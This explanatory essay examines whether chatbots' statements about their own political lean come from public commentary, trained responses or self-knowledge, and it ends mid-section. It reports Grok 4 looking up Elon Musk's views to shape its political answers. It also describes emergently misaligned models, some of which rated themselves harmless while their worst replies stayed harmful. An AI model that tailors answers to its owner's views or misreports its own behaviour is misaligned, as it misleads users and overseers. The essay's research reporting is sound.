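# Where language models' statements about their own political bias come from

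## What chatbots say about their own political lean, and where the answer could come from

Large language models are AI systems that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. Most people encounter them as chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, researchers, journalists and the companies behind the chatbots have tested whether these systems have a political lean, a measurable tendency to favour one side across many questions. Most of the published tests have found a lean to the left.

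People also ask chatbots about their own political lean or bias, and these self-assessments differ a good deal. Some models describe themselves as neutral. Others answer that they probably lean left and mention studies that found this. Such an answer could repeat what people have published about chatbots, draw on something about the model itself, or be a reply that the developer trained into it.

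### Six models, one question

Opper sells access to many AI models through one interface. For its *AI Roundtable Poll*, it asked six of them whether they would consider their "training and responses" left-leaning, right-leaning or "perfectly centrist". Five chose centrist, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose left-leaning.

Claude began its explanation by citing "multiple independent studies" that had found a slight left-leaning bias in large language models, including the GPT and Claude families. To explain the bias, it said that text from the internet, universities and newsrooms skews somewhat left on social and cultural issues, and that the later stages of training favour values such as inclusivity and harm reduction, which are currently associated with the left in American politics. It also cited political compass quizzes, on which "these models" score as slightly left-libertarian. Nearly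 every sentence was about language models as a class, and "I" appeared only near the end, where Claude concluded that choosing "centrist" would be less honest. The explanation didn't mention anything Claude had written on a political subject.

The models that chose centrist mostly cited their design. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cited training intended to support neutrality, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cited its alignment training and operating guidelines. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, cited its design principles but added that some analyses find subtle biases in AI systems. Sonar Pro, from the search company Perplexity, cited instructions that require professional neutrality. Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, cited xAI's aims, but also political compass quizzes that supposedly place it near the centre, and left-leaning tendencies observed in "other LLMs like GPT or Claude".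 Grok's answer therefore also relied on outside testing, but reached the opposite conclusion about itself.

These are single answers that a vendor published, and they serve only as illustration. Wunderlich's *About the AI Roundtable* explains that each model in a poll answers once, independently, and has to pick an option and give its reasoning. Models often answer the same question differently on different runs, which is why Wunderlich's earlier test of 53 models on a trick question used ten runs for each. The wording also matters, because "perfectly centrist" sets a high bar, and Claude's explanation twice rejected perfect centrism in particular. This poll can't show how often Claude admits to a lean.

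### How an answer gets into a chatbot

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, and adjusts its weights, the model's internal numbers, to make the correct continuation more likely. Meta reports using more than 30 trillion tokens for its Llama 4 models (*The Llama 4 herd*, 2025). Pretraining text includes writing about chatbots. If many documents follow the words "language models tend to" with a remark about left-leaning bias, the model becomes more likely to produce that continuation, even without such a document in its prompt. The text also contains political opinions, so pretraining can give a model both a political lean and statements about such leans to repeat. This is a large part of why it is hard to establish where a model's self-assessment comes from.

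Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Meta's sequence for Llama 4 is fairly typical. The model first imitates chosen example dialogues. It then writes its own answers, and training reinforces the ones that score well. A final, light round of training adjusts the model towards the preferred answer in pairs. Developers can aim this stage directly at politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists first-person character traits that the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. One of them has the model try to answer so that nobody could identify it as either conservative or liberal. That trait covers political conversation in general, but it is close to an instruction for answering questions about the model's own politics, and on its face it favours "centrist", the option Claude did not choose.

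Another possible source, after training, is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In the prompt for its own website and app, Anthropic tells Claude to be even-handed on politics. Customers who connect to the model directly don't have to use that prompt, so the same Claude can answer under different instructions in different places. Wunderlich says Opper's polls send no system prompt, yet Sonar Pro's answer referred to its "core instructions" and to a "provided context". Perplexity may add instructions on its own side, or the model may have produced the claim without any, and the published answer is consistent with both.

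The remaining possible source is live web search. A chatbot with search can fetch pages while it answers and add their text to the model's input. Its self-assessment may therefore be a summary of recent news, and may depend on which pages the search engine ranked first. OpenAI left search out of the bias tests in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) because finding and selecting sources involves separate systems, so the results describe ChatGPT without search.

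### What a model could have read

Public commentary on chatbot bias, meaning research papers, press reports, posts and company statements, goes back almost to ChatGPT's release. According to Brookings' *The politics of AI*, researchers in Munich and Hamburg posted a preprint in January 2023 that attributed a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation" to ChatGPT. Claude's use of the term "left-libertarian" is only weak evidence of copying, since the political compass quiz uses the same vocabulary for its quadrants.

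Brookings also tested a claim, reported by Forbes that February, that ChatGPT would write a poem about President Biden but refused to write one about Donald Trump. Brookings got the same result in mid-April, but by early May ChatGPT would write the Trump poem. Articles about the refusal remained available after ChatGPT's behavior changed, and anyone assembling training data later could have collected them.

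In other work from that period, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a tool that compares a model's answers with public opinion polls. They found that some models expressed the dominant view of certain groups and underrepresented other groups, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*.

Giving chatbots political quizzes has since become routine. Maxim Lott's website *Tracking AI* gives them the Political Compass test every day and publishes the answers. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three such questionnaires, ten times each, and placed 96.3% of them in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Political Compass. Rephrasing the prompts for seven of the models barely changed the scores, and differences between models explained over 90% of the variance.

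Papers in this field tend to open with a sentence summarizing earlier findings, which a model can easily learn. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) begin by describing a "consistent liberal orientation" in most commercial models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) says the literature frequently finds models "moderate to slightly left-leaning". Claude's wording in the Opper poll, a "slight left-leaning bias", is close to that phrase.

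In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked readers to judge the models' slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed Americans pairs of anonymised answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, with Democrats and Republicans agreeing that nearly all the models were biased towards Democratic views. Perceived slant varied by company, according to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). Readers rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, at four times the level of Google's, and on average could not tell Google's or DeepSeek's from neutral. They ranked xAI's models second for leftward slant, although the company advertises a commitment to unbiased output.

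This study also found that instructing a model to be neutral reduced the slant readers perceived, so a model's lean depends on its instructions as well as on the model itself. Hall told Harrison that AI cannot yet predict users' perceptions accurately. If a model assessed its own lean by judging how its text would read to users, the assessment would therefore be unreliable.

In the most widely reported recent test, from June 2026, the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and counted how often an answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the left-only shares as 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. The share was 50% for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave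 both sides in 93% of its answers and only the left-leaning side in the other 7%.

The method drew heavy criticism, and much of it seems right. The Post's instructions limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. One critic reran the questions with the same instructions and came close to the Post's figure for GPT-5.5, but the left-only share fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% with no instructions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same changes lowered the share from 38% to about 17% and then 9%. Some questions also credited the right with positions that few Republicans hold, such as using the military to conquer new territory. The Decoder adds that on certain topics the right-leaning answer conflicts with scientific consensus, so "balance" would mean distorting the facts. The measure can also understate a left-wing lean, because it would count a model as balanced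 if it always listed both sides and then always recommended the left-wing policy. The test is decent evidence that some lean exists in some models, but it is a poor guide to how large that lean is.

Press coverage compressed the result further. Wulfsohn's (2026) Fox News article, *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, carried a summary line saying that ChatGPT "showed left-leaning bias 80% of the time". The Post's test counted one-sided answers of 30 words or fewer, but a reader, or a model in training, could take that line as a much broader claim. The test came too late for the pretraining of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier version than the one the newspaper examined, but later models may well learn from it and from articles like Wulfsohn's.

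Developers have also given their own accounts, which differ. Meta called it "well-known" that all leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and blamed the training data available on the internet, the same cause Claude listed first. OpenAI used about 500 prompts on 100 topics and reported that responses were nearly objective on neutral questions and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show any political bias.

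Anthropic sent 1,350 pairs of requests to six models, with each pair approaching one topic from opposing sides. A Claude model then graded whether the two replies were equally helpful. Anthropic's own two models scored 94% and 95% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. A model trained on all this could draw on it to answer either "slightly left" or "even-handed", so repeating public commentary would not by itself determine which answer it gives.

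### Being right and knowing why

A model's description of its own political lean can be accurate even if it doesn't depend on that lean. A Dutchman who has never measured himself but has read that Dutch men are tall might tell a stranger over the phone that he is probably tall. He may well be right, but he would have given the same answer if he were short. Similarly, a model trained on text that describes models like it as left-leaning can describe itself that way, and be right because it happens to be typical.

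A model's description of its own political lean could depend on how it behaves or on what it has read about chatbots. If a developer changed how the model treats political subjects, but not what it had read about chatbots, and its self-assessment changed to match, the self-assessment would depend on the model's behaviour. If the self-assessment changed only when the model had read different things about chatbots, with its behaviour unchanged, it would depend on that commentary. Comparing a single answer with a single test of lean can't show either kind of dependence.

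In the Opper poll, Gemini answered "centrist", which fits the Post's later finding for the same version of the model. But its explanation consisted of general remarks about how developers train AI models to minimise political bias. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer with much the same explanation, and its successor, GPT-5.5, had the most one-sided record in the Post's test. Because the explanation fits both models equally well, it cannot be what makes Gemini's answer right. The stated reason may also differ from the real one, since the explanation is more text from the same model and may omit whatever produced the answer.

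It is hard to settle whether a model describes its own lean accurately, because different measures give different results. Sakhawat and colleagues found no significant link between a model's position on the political quizzes and its errors in labelling the bias of news articles, so a lean in one kind of task may be absent in another. A model that calls itself "slightly left-leaning" can be right about its quiz answers but wrong about how it handles a request for an essay. Measured lean can also change with who appears to be asking. And as *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* points out, political neutrality has no settled definition, so "bias" has none either.

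There are three main accounts of what a model's statements about its own political lean depend on. On the commentary account, the model is repeating public commentary about chatbots, or inferring from it that a system of its type probably leans the same way. On the self-knowledge account, the answer depends at least partly on how the model tends to behave across situations, whether or not it can put those tendencies into words. On the trained-response account, the model learned the answer in post-training or fits it to the person asking. More than one account can apply to a single reply. For example, a model may have learned about studies of chatbots' political lean in pretraining, while post-training determines whether it mentions them or calls itself neutral.

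## The case that the answer repeats what people have written about chatbots

The commentary account begins with an advantage. In the Opper poll, Claude cited "multiple independent studies", and it could only have learned about those from text, because nothing a model might detect about itself would reveal what researchers have published. It is less clear where the verdict came from. Claude could have taken "slightly left" from the same studies, or it could have reached that verdict some other way and cited the studies in support. The argument that models borrow the verdict too runs like this:

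1. The text that developers train models on contains many claims that chatbots lean left.
2. A model can apply claims about chatbots to itself.
3. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own political tendencies.
4. So when a model answers that it probably leans left, those claims are the likeliest source.

Step 4 is a judgement about which explanation is most likely, so it doesn't strictly follow from the other steps, and it weakens if another source is about as likely. The experiments that bear on the argument mostly concern names, languages and invented chatbots. They show what models can do in general, but none of them involved asking a model about its own political lean.

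### What there is to repeat

The first premise is easy to support up to a point. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) scored popular models with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that compares a person's views with the positions of political parties. They found a bias towards left-leaning parties, strongest in the larger models. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with real ones and reported left-leaning or centrist tendencies and a negative bias towards right-wing conservative parties. Papers like these include details beyond the general claim that chatbots lean left. For example, a model that had learned about *Large Means Left* and knew it was a large model could infer that its own lean is stronger than average.

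But the number of papers doesn't show how often such claims appear in training data, and outsiders can't check because the companies behind the leading chatbots generally don't publish their pretraining text. Besides the companies' own claims of even-handedness, that text presumably contains saved conversations in which a chatbot says it has no political views, so the first premise doesn't establish which claim a model will repeat.

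### From "chatbots lean left" to "I lean left"

The second premise relies on out-of-context learning (researchers usually call it out-of-context reasoning), in which a model uses a fact from its training documents that the prompt doesn't state. To assess its own politics this way, the model would combine a claim about language models that it learned in pretraining with the role of an AI assistant that post-training or a system prompt gave it. When a user asks whether it is biased, even without mentioning a study or the left, the model would have to infer that the assistant probably leans left because it is a language model and language models tend to lean left.

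In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) illustrate how someone can learn facts about himself without realizing they apply to him. They imagine that Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads about Brad Pitt in a newspaper. If he read that Pitt needed daily medication, he wouldn't look for any until he realized that he might be Pitt. A model could likewise have learned a great deal about language models without ever applying it to itself.

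To test whether models can act on descriptions they were trained on, the researchers invented seven chatbots and wrote documents about them. One chatbot, Pangolin, answers in German. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by continuing its training on these documents. The test prompt named Pangolin and asked a question in English, without mentioning German. When the training set repeated one sentence about each chatbot 300 times, GPT-3 performed the right task at most 6% of the time, against 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 different wordings of each description ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), the figure rose to 17%. When the prompt mentioned only the company behind the chatbot, so that the model had to combine two documents, the best result was 9%.

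These figures are low, but the models were old, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. Two details also suggest that a political self-assessment would be easier than answering in German. The models learned because the descriptions were worded in varied ways, and public commentary on chatbot bias is already varied. The models were also better at recalling descriptions than at acting on them, and even the smallest learned to recall them about as well as possible. A model only has to recall a description to call itself left-leaning.

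Berglund and colleagues also tested what happens when documents disagree. They attributed conflicting descriptions of each chatbot to two invented news outlets. For some of the chatbots, they added unattributed descriptions, which agreed with one outlet more often than with the other. When these agreed with one outlet 75% of the time, the model followed that outlet's descriptions for 92% of the remaining chatbots. If this carries over, a model that has read both that chatbots lean left and that they are even-handed may follow whichever kind of source agrees more often with the rest of its training text.

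A later experiment came closer to self-description. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on questions and answers about three invented chatbots: Pangolin again; Albatross, which answers only yes or no and is always wrong; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The training text described the chatbots' behaviour but gave no examples. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in which the assistant had replied in one of these styles, and asked the model its name and how it behaves.

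With no earlier replies to go on, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time, and this rose to at least 84% after one or more German replies. It knew the name only from descriptions, and these alone were enough for it to claim the name about half the time, though fine-tuning on such a small set of texts probably made the name unusually prominent. The increase after earlier replies didn't appear for Albatross or Axolotl, or in GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4o became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's style of reply.

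In a second experiment, the researchers trained the behaviour into GPT-4o instead of putting example replies in the prompt. Over seven rounds, they fine-tuned the model on replies with more and more words that begin with vowels, never pairing these replies with the name Axolotl. At first the model called itself Axolotl more often, but the rate began to fall after the second round. From the sixth round it was lower than at the start, although the model's replies had become more like Axolotl's. The researchers suggest that the later training may have made the model forget the earlier descriptions.

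This evidence only partly supports the commentary account. The model could only have learned the name from the descriptions, but its own behaviour affected whether it used the name. Similarly, a model could learn the phrase "left-leaning" from published studies, while its own tendencies affect whether it applies the phrase to itself. For the commentary account to be right, the model would have to apply the phrase regardless of how it behaved.

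Imran and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The model may take two hidden steps, from the German replies to the description and then from the description to the name. Or training may have stored the name and the description so close together that activating one also activates the other. If the second is right, a model could associate "AI assistant" with "left-leaning" without inferring anything about itself, and its answer would be closer to plain repetition.

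Text may shape an assistant even if it isn't about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants absorb traits from human characters in training stories when those characters resemble them, for example in being helpful and friendly. The finding is about behaviour, but it suggests that models don't fully separate text about themselves from text about others.

### Models that give another model's name

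Some models have described themselves as another company's product. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, asked 27 models about their identity, and seven answered incorrectly, most often by naming the wrong creator. Users had already reported that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed in Chinese to be Wenxin, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, and that Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer. iFlytek blamed training data that contained links to OpenAI's pages.

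Li and colleagues compared the models' outputs and concluded that the confused models were not copies of the ones they named. They suspect that a model draws on mentions of other models in its pretraining text if fine-tuning hasn't taught it its own identity, but they didn't trace any answer to a document. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) makes the related conjecture that GPT's outputs are common in the training data of many other models. If so, models may be repeating other chatbots' replies as well as commentary about chatbots. A model that learned "I am ChatGPT" from a saved conversation could also have learned ChatGPT's usual answer to questions about its politics, which may well be a claim of neutrality.

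Part of the confusion comes from how the question is worded. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, connected to GPT-4o directly, with no system prompt, and asked which version of Claude it was. It routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.0. Gemini 2.0 Flash also usually accepted that it was Claude. When the researchers instead asked which AI model it was, GPT-4o usually said that it was based on GPT-4, and Gemini usually said that Google had trained it. On ChatGPT's website, where the system prompt opens with "You are ChatGPT", GPT-4o corrected the false question every time. So these models often accepted a false assumption when they had little information to contradict it.

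The name in the prompt can also change what a model associates with itself. Lehr and colleagues used the system prompt to tell GPT-4o that it was Kingo, an invented chatbot, and asked it to match the names "GPT" and "Kingo" with positive and negative words. It gave Kingo the positive words almost every time, but favoured GPT when the prompt said it was ChatGPT. Kingo had no reputation to draw on, so the preference must have come from the label. A real name could also bring a public reputation, including a political one, but the study didn't test that.

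More recent models are much better at naming themselves. Lehr and colleagues put the same questions to four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Without a system prompt, the models gave the right model family in 314 of 320 replies, even when the question assumed the wrong one. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) also found that the ten models it tested could generally identify their own family.

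The same ten models did badly at recognising their own writing. When Bai and colleagues asked them to pick a text's author from a list of all ten, they were right about 10% of the time, no better than chance. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often associated good writing with those families, so they seem to have guessed by reputation. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* reports that models were better at identifying members of their own family than at identifying other models, so the result may depend on the task. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out on the grounds that OpenAI had not released GPT-5 yet. Most of a new model's pretraining text was written before the model existed, so most of the commentary it could apply to itself is about earlier models.

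Models now name themselves more accurately, which removes the most obvious sign that they copy their self-descriptions from elsewhere. But this is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a developer can train a name into a model. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it gave the same prepared introduction in reply to every question about its identity. A model that knows it is Claude has mainly learned which published findings to cite when asked about its political bias.

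### Looking the answer up

A chatbot with web search can repeat commentary that it didn't learn in training. In July 2025, xAI explained two faults in Grok 4 in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Grok has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was Grok 4 from xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Elon Musk had said in order to align itself with the company.

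Users had seen these searches in the reasoning that Grok displayed. In one case described in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), a user asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Its system prompt told it to seek sources representing all parties and didn't tell it to consult Musk. When asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a longer answer that drew on a range of sources. xAI later added an instruction not to base responses on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

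Grok's recorded searches are the clearest evidence that a chatbot can answer questions about itself from what other people have written. But none of these questions asked Grok to assess its own political bias. The surname question was about Grok itself, while the political ones asked for its view of a conflict or a policy, and for those Grok looked up its owner's opinions, not research on chatbot bias. Willison thought there was a good chance the behaviour was unintended. When a model answers without searching, there is no such record to check.

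### What training rewards

The third premise fits pretraining well, since information about how a model itself handles political subjects would rarely help it predict other people's text. Berglund and colleagues point out that pretraining does not aim to make a model's statements about itself accurate, but they add that later training on human feedback does reward accurate ones.

Some of a model's statements about itself are easy to check, such as its name or whether it can open a web page, but its political lean is much harder to check. To reward a model for correctly answering that it leans slightly left, a developer would first have to measure the lean, and different measures give different results. A human rater who sees a single answer can only judge whether it sounds right, and the rater may have read the same news reports that the model was trained on. Post-training could therefore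 reward agreement with public commentary even when the developer wants accuracy.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model when its explanation of its behaviour matches its actual responses. If a developer used this method on political subjects, the third premise would be false for that model.

A bigger problem is that a model can acquire an ability that nobody rewarded. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models of several sizes to make choices for 100 characters with randomly generated preferences, but never trained them to report those preferences. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still came to report them faithfully as its training on the choices continued. Because the preferences were random, it can't have learned them from public commentary. This was a narrow task about characters, not about the model's own politics, but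 it shows that a lack of reward doesn't rule out accurate self-reports. The third premise therefore only makes self-knowledge about politics less likely.

### Evidence that would fit any chatbot

In a philosophical version of the commentary account, *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that language models' reports about themselves rest on the wrong kind of information to count as introspection. Someone who feels hungry can be wrong about whether the feeling is really hunger, but can't sensibly wonder whether somebody else is feeling it. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. On the view Zakharova favours, people have this immunity because they get the information in a way that already makes it about themselves.

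Zakharova's main example is an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan, who had a model write a text and then judge whether its own temperature was high or low. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The model could often work out the answer from the style of the text, but it could have done the same with a text by another model. It would still make sense for it to ask, "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?" Zakharova concludes that the model inferred its answer from public information, as any reader could.

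A political self-assessment based on published studies is even further from introspection than the temperature experiment, in which the model was at least judging its own text. The claim that language models lean left because of their training data supports the same conclusion about Claude, GPT or Gemini, and someone who had never used any of them could reach it. This fits a finding in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) that models' self-reports read like descriptions of assistants in general. Such evidence also allows a model to claim that it is an exception, as Grok did in the Opper poll.

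However, Zakharova's standard is stricter than the self-knowledge account requires. If a model reread several of its own essays, noticed that they favoured left-wing policies, and described itself as left-leaning, she wouldn't count this as introspection, because the model could judge anyone's essays in the same way. But its self-assessment would depend on how it behaves, which is enough for the self-knowledge account. People sometimes learn about their own politics in this way, such as by looking back at how they have voted.

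The argument also shows only that a model could have borrowed its answer. A doctor with a migraine could describe the symptoms from a textbook or from her own experience, and her listener can't tell which just by knowing that the textbook exists. In the clearest cases of borrowing, the description was invented or false. GPT-4o was not Claude, and only the researchers who used Pangolin had written about it. The answer "I probably lean left" is often true, so readers can't identify its source in the same way. Commentary could even have helped make it true, since *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about AI in pretraining changes how models behave.

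Borrowing is still the best first guess for an answer like Claude's, which offered only public evidence about models as a class.

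## The case that models know something about their own dispositions

Researchers have given models new traits and kept descriptions of those traits out of the training data, so the models had no description to copy. When asked about themselves, the models often described the traits correctly. These experiments are the main support for the self-knowledge account, although none of them asked a model about its political lean.

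### Predicting their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, define introspection as access to facts about oneself that can't be derived from one's training data. A model passes their test if it reports such a fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably fails, because the developer likely put the name in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" fails if the training data included many corrections of the model's arithmetic, but might pass otherwise. By this standard, Claude's statement that it leans left would fail if another model trained on the same studies would say the same about Claude.

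To apply the definition, the researchers asked models about replies they had not yet given. Some questions were trivial, such as what the second character of the reply would be. Others asked whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 such questions, with answers taken from its own recorded behaviour. They then trained a second model on the same questions and answers and compared the two on tasks that neither had seen in training.

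Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. When GPT-4o's behaviour was the target, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general capability can't alone explain the results. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

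A follow-up experiment is more relevant to politics. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where this changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. For choices with an ethical side, such as the wealth-seeking ones, the figures were 76% and 24%. Changing the model's choices also changed its predictions about them, although nobody had told it about the change.

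The ability is limited. Before the training in self-prediction, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, they couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model works out the start of its reply internally and uses that to make its prediction, which would only work for short replies. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

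A model might be able to predict its answer to one item on a political quiz in this way. But much of a political lean shows up in longer replies, such as in the choice of arguments in an essay, and a self-assessment would have to sum up many such replies.

A model's advantage in describing itself can also extend to closely related models. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B generally described these features better than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, but its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, described them just as well as Llama 3.1 8B did. This suggests that the advantage comes from having internals similar to those of the model being described. The researchers also found that models often need training before they can give such explanations.

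### Traits with no commentary to repeat

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models only on examples of a behaviour, such as always taking the riskier of two options. The examples didn't label which option was risky, and the models weren't trained to predict themselves. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Other models learned to write code with security flaws and could later report that their code was insecure. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that the training data contained no statement like "GPT-4o is risk-seeking" for the models to repeat.

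Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reran these experiments on models whose weights anyone can download. They asked blunt questions, such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and counted how often the answer fitted the trained behaviour. Google's Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned to take risks, gave fitting answers 100% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, fine-tuned to write insecure code, did so 82% of the time. A larger Gemma model learned to get the other person in a conversation to say a secret word. Asked about the word in various ways, it gave fitting answers 72% of the time for "ring" and 68% for "spring".

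A model choosing between "risk" and "safety" has an even chance of being right by luck. Plunkett and colleagues therefore tested whether models could report something much more detailed. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, which differed in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then multiplied each attribute by its weight, and the character chose the option with the higher total.

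The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices, 50 by each character, without showing either model the weights. They used another 5,000 choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). They then asked each model, in separate conversations, how heavily it was weighing each attribute when deciding for Macbeth and the other characters.

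The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Before fine-tuning, the same models' reports correlated with those weights at 0.10 and −0.01, so neither common sense nor text from their earlier training could explain much of the result. When the researchers also trained the models on examples of correct reports, the correlations for characters left out of that training rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

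Plunkett and colleagues then added 100 characters for whom the models had seen no choices, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. The weights came from the models' existing ideas about what such a character would want, so this test is more like testing an ordinary political lean. Reported and actual weights correlated at 0.46 and 0.40, rising to 0.71 and 0.70 after the training in reporting. But because these weights weren't random, a model that knew what most people look for in a cereal could have guessed a good part of them, just as a model that knows what most chatbots are like could guess its own politics.

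Fine-tuning can also change a model far more broadly than its training examples would suggest. For instance, a model trained on wrong answers to trivia questions can become harmful in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models' descriptions of themselves reflect this change. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then tried to reverse the effect by fine-tuning on correct answers or secure code.

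At each stage, the researchers gave the models 320 provocative prompts, collected ten replies to each, and scored the most harmful one. They also had the models rate themselves, on scales such as harmless to harmful, in four ways: choosing a word, choosing a point on a scale, giving a number, and answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. The averages below run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

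| Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.07 | near 0 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions of the models, measured and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the self-ratings clearly carried information about behaviour. But after training on correct trivia answers (the third row), the models' self-rated harmfulness fell by about three quarters, while their measured harmfulness fell by less than half. Most of this gap came from the two smaller models, which described themselves as largely harmless although their worst replies were still quite harmful.

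The part of the study closest to politics gave the least consistent results. The models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists often use to compare liberals with conservatives, and separately rated themselves on the values it covers. After training on wrong trivia answers, the models' self-ratings on equality and purity shifted away from the original models' self-ratings, but their questionnaire answers on those values didn't shift. In the models trained on insecure code, the questionnaire answers sometimes pointed in the opposite direction from the self-ratings. Vaugrante and colleagues attribute some of these inconsistencies to ambiguous questions.

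### One direction can be enough

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can push the model towards a concept or behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that fine-tuning of the kind Betley and colleagues used often amounts to little more than adding a steering vector.

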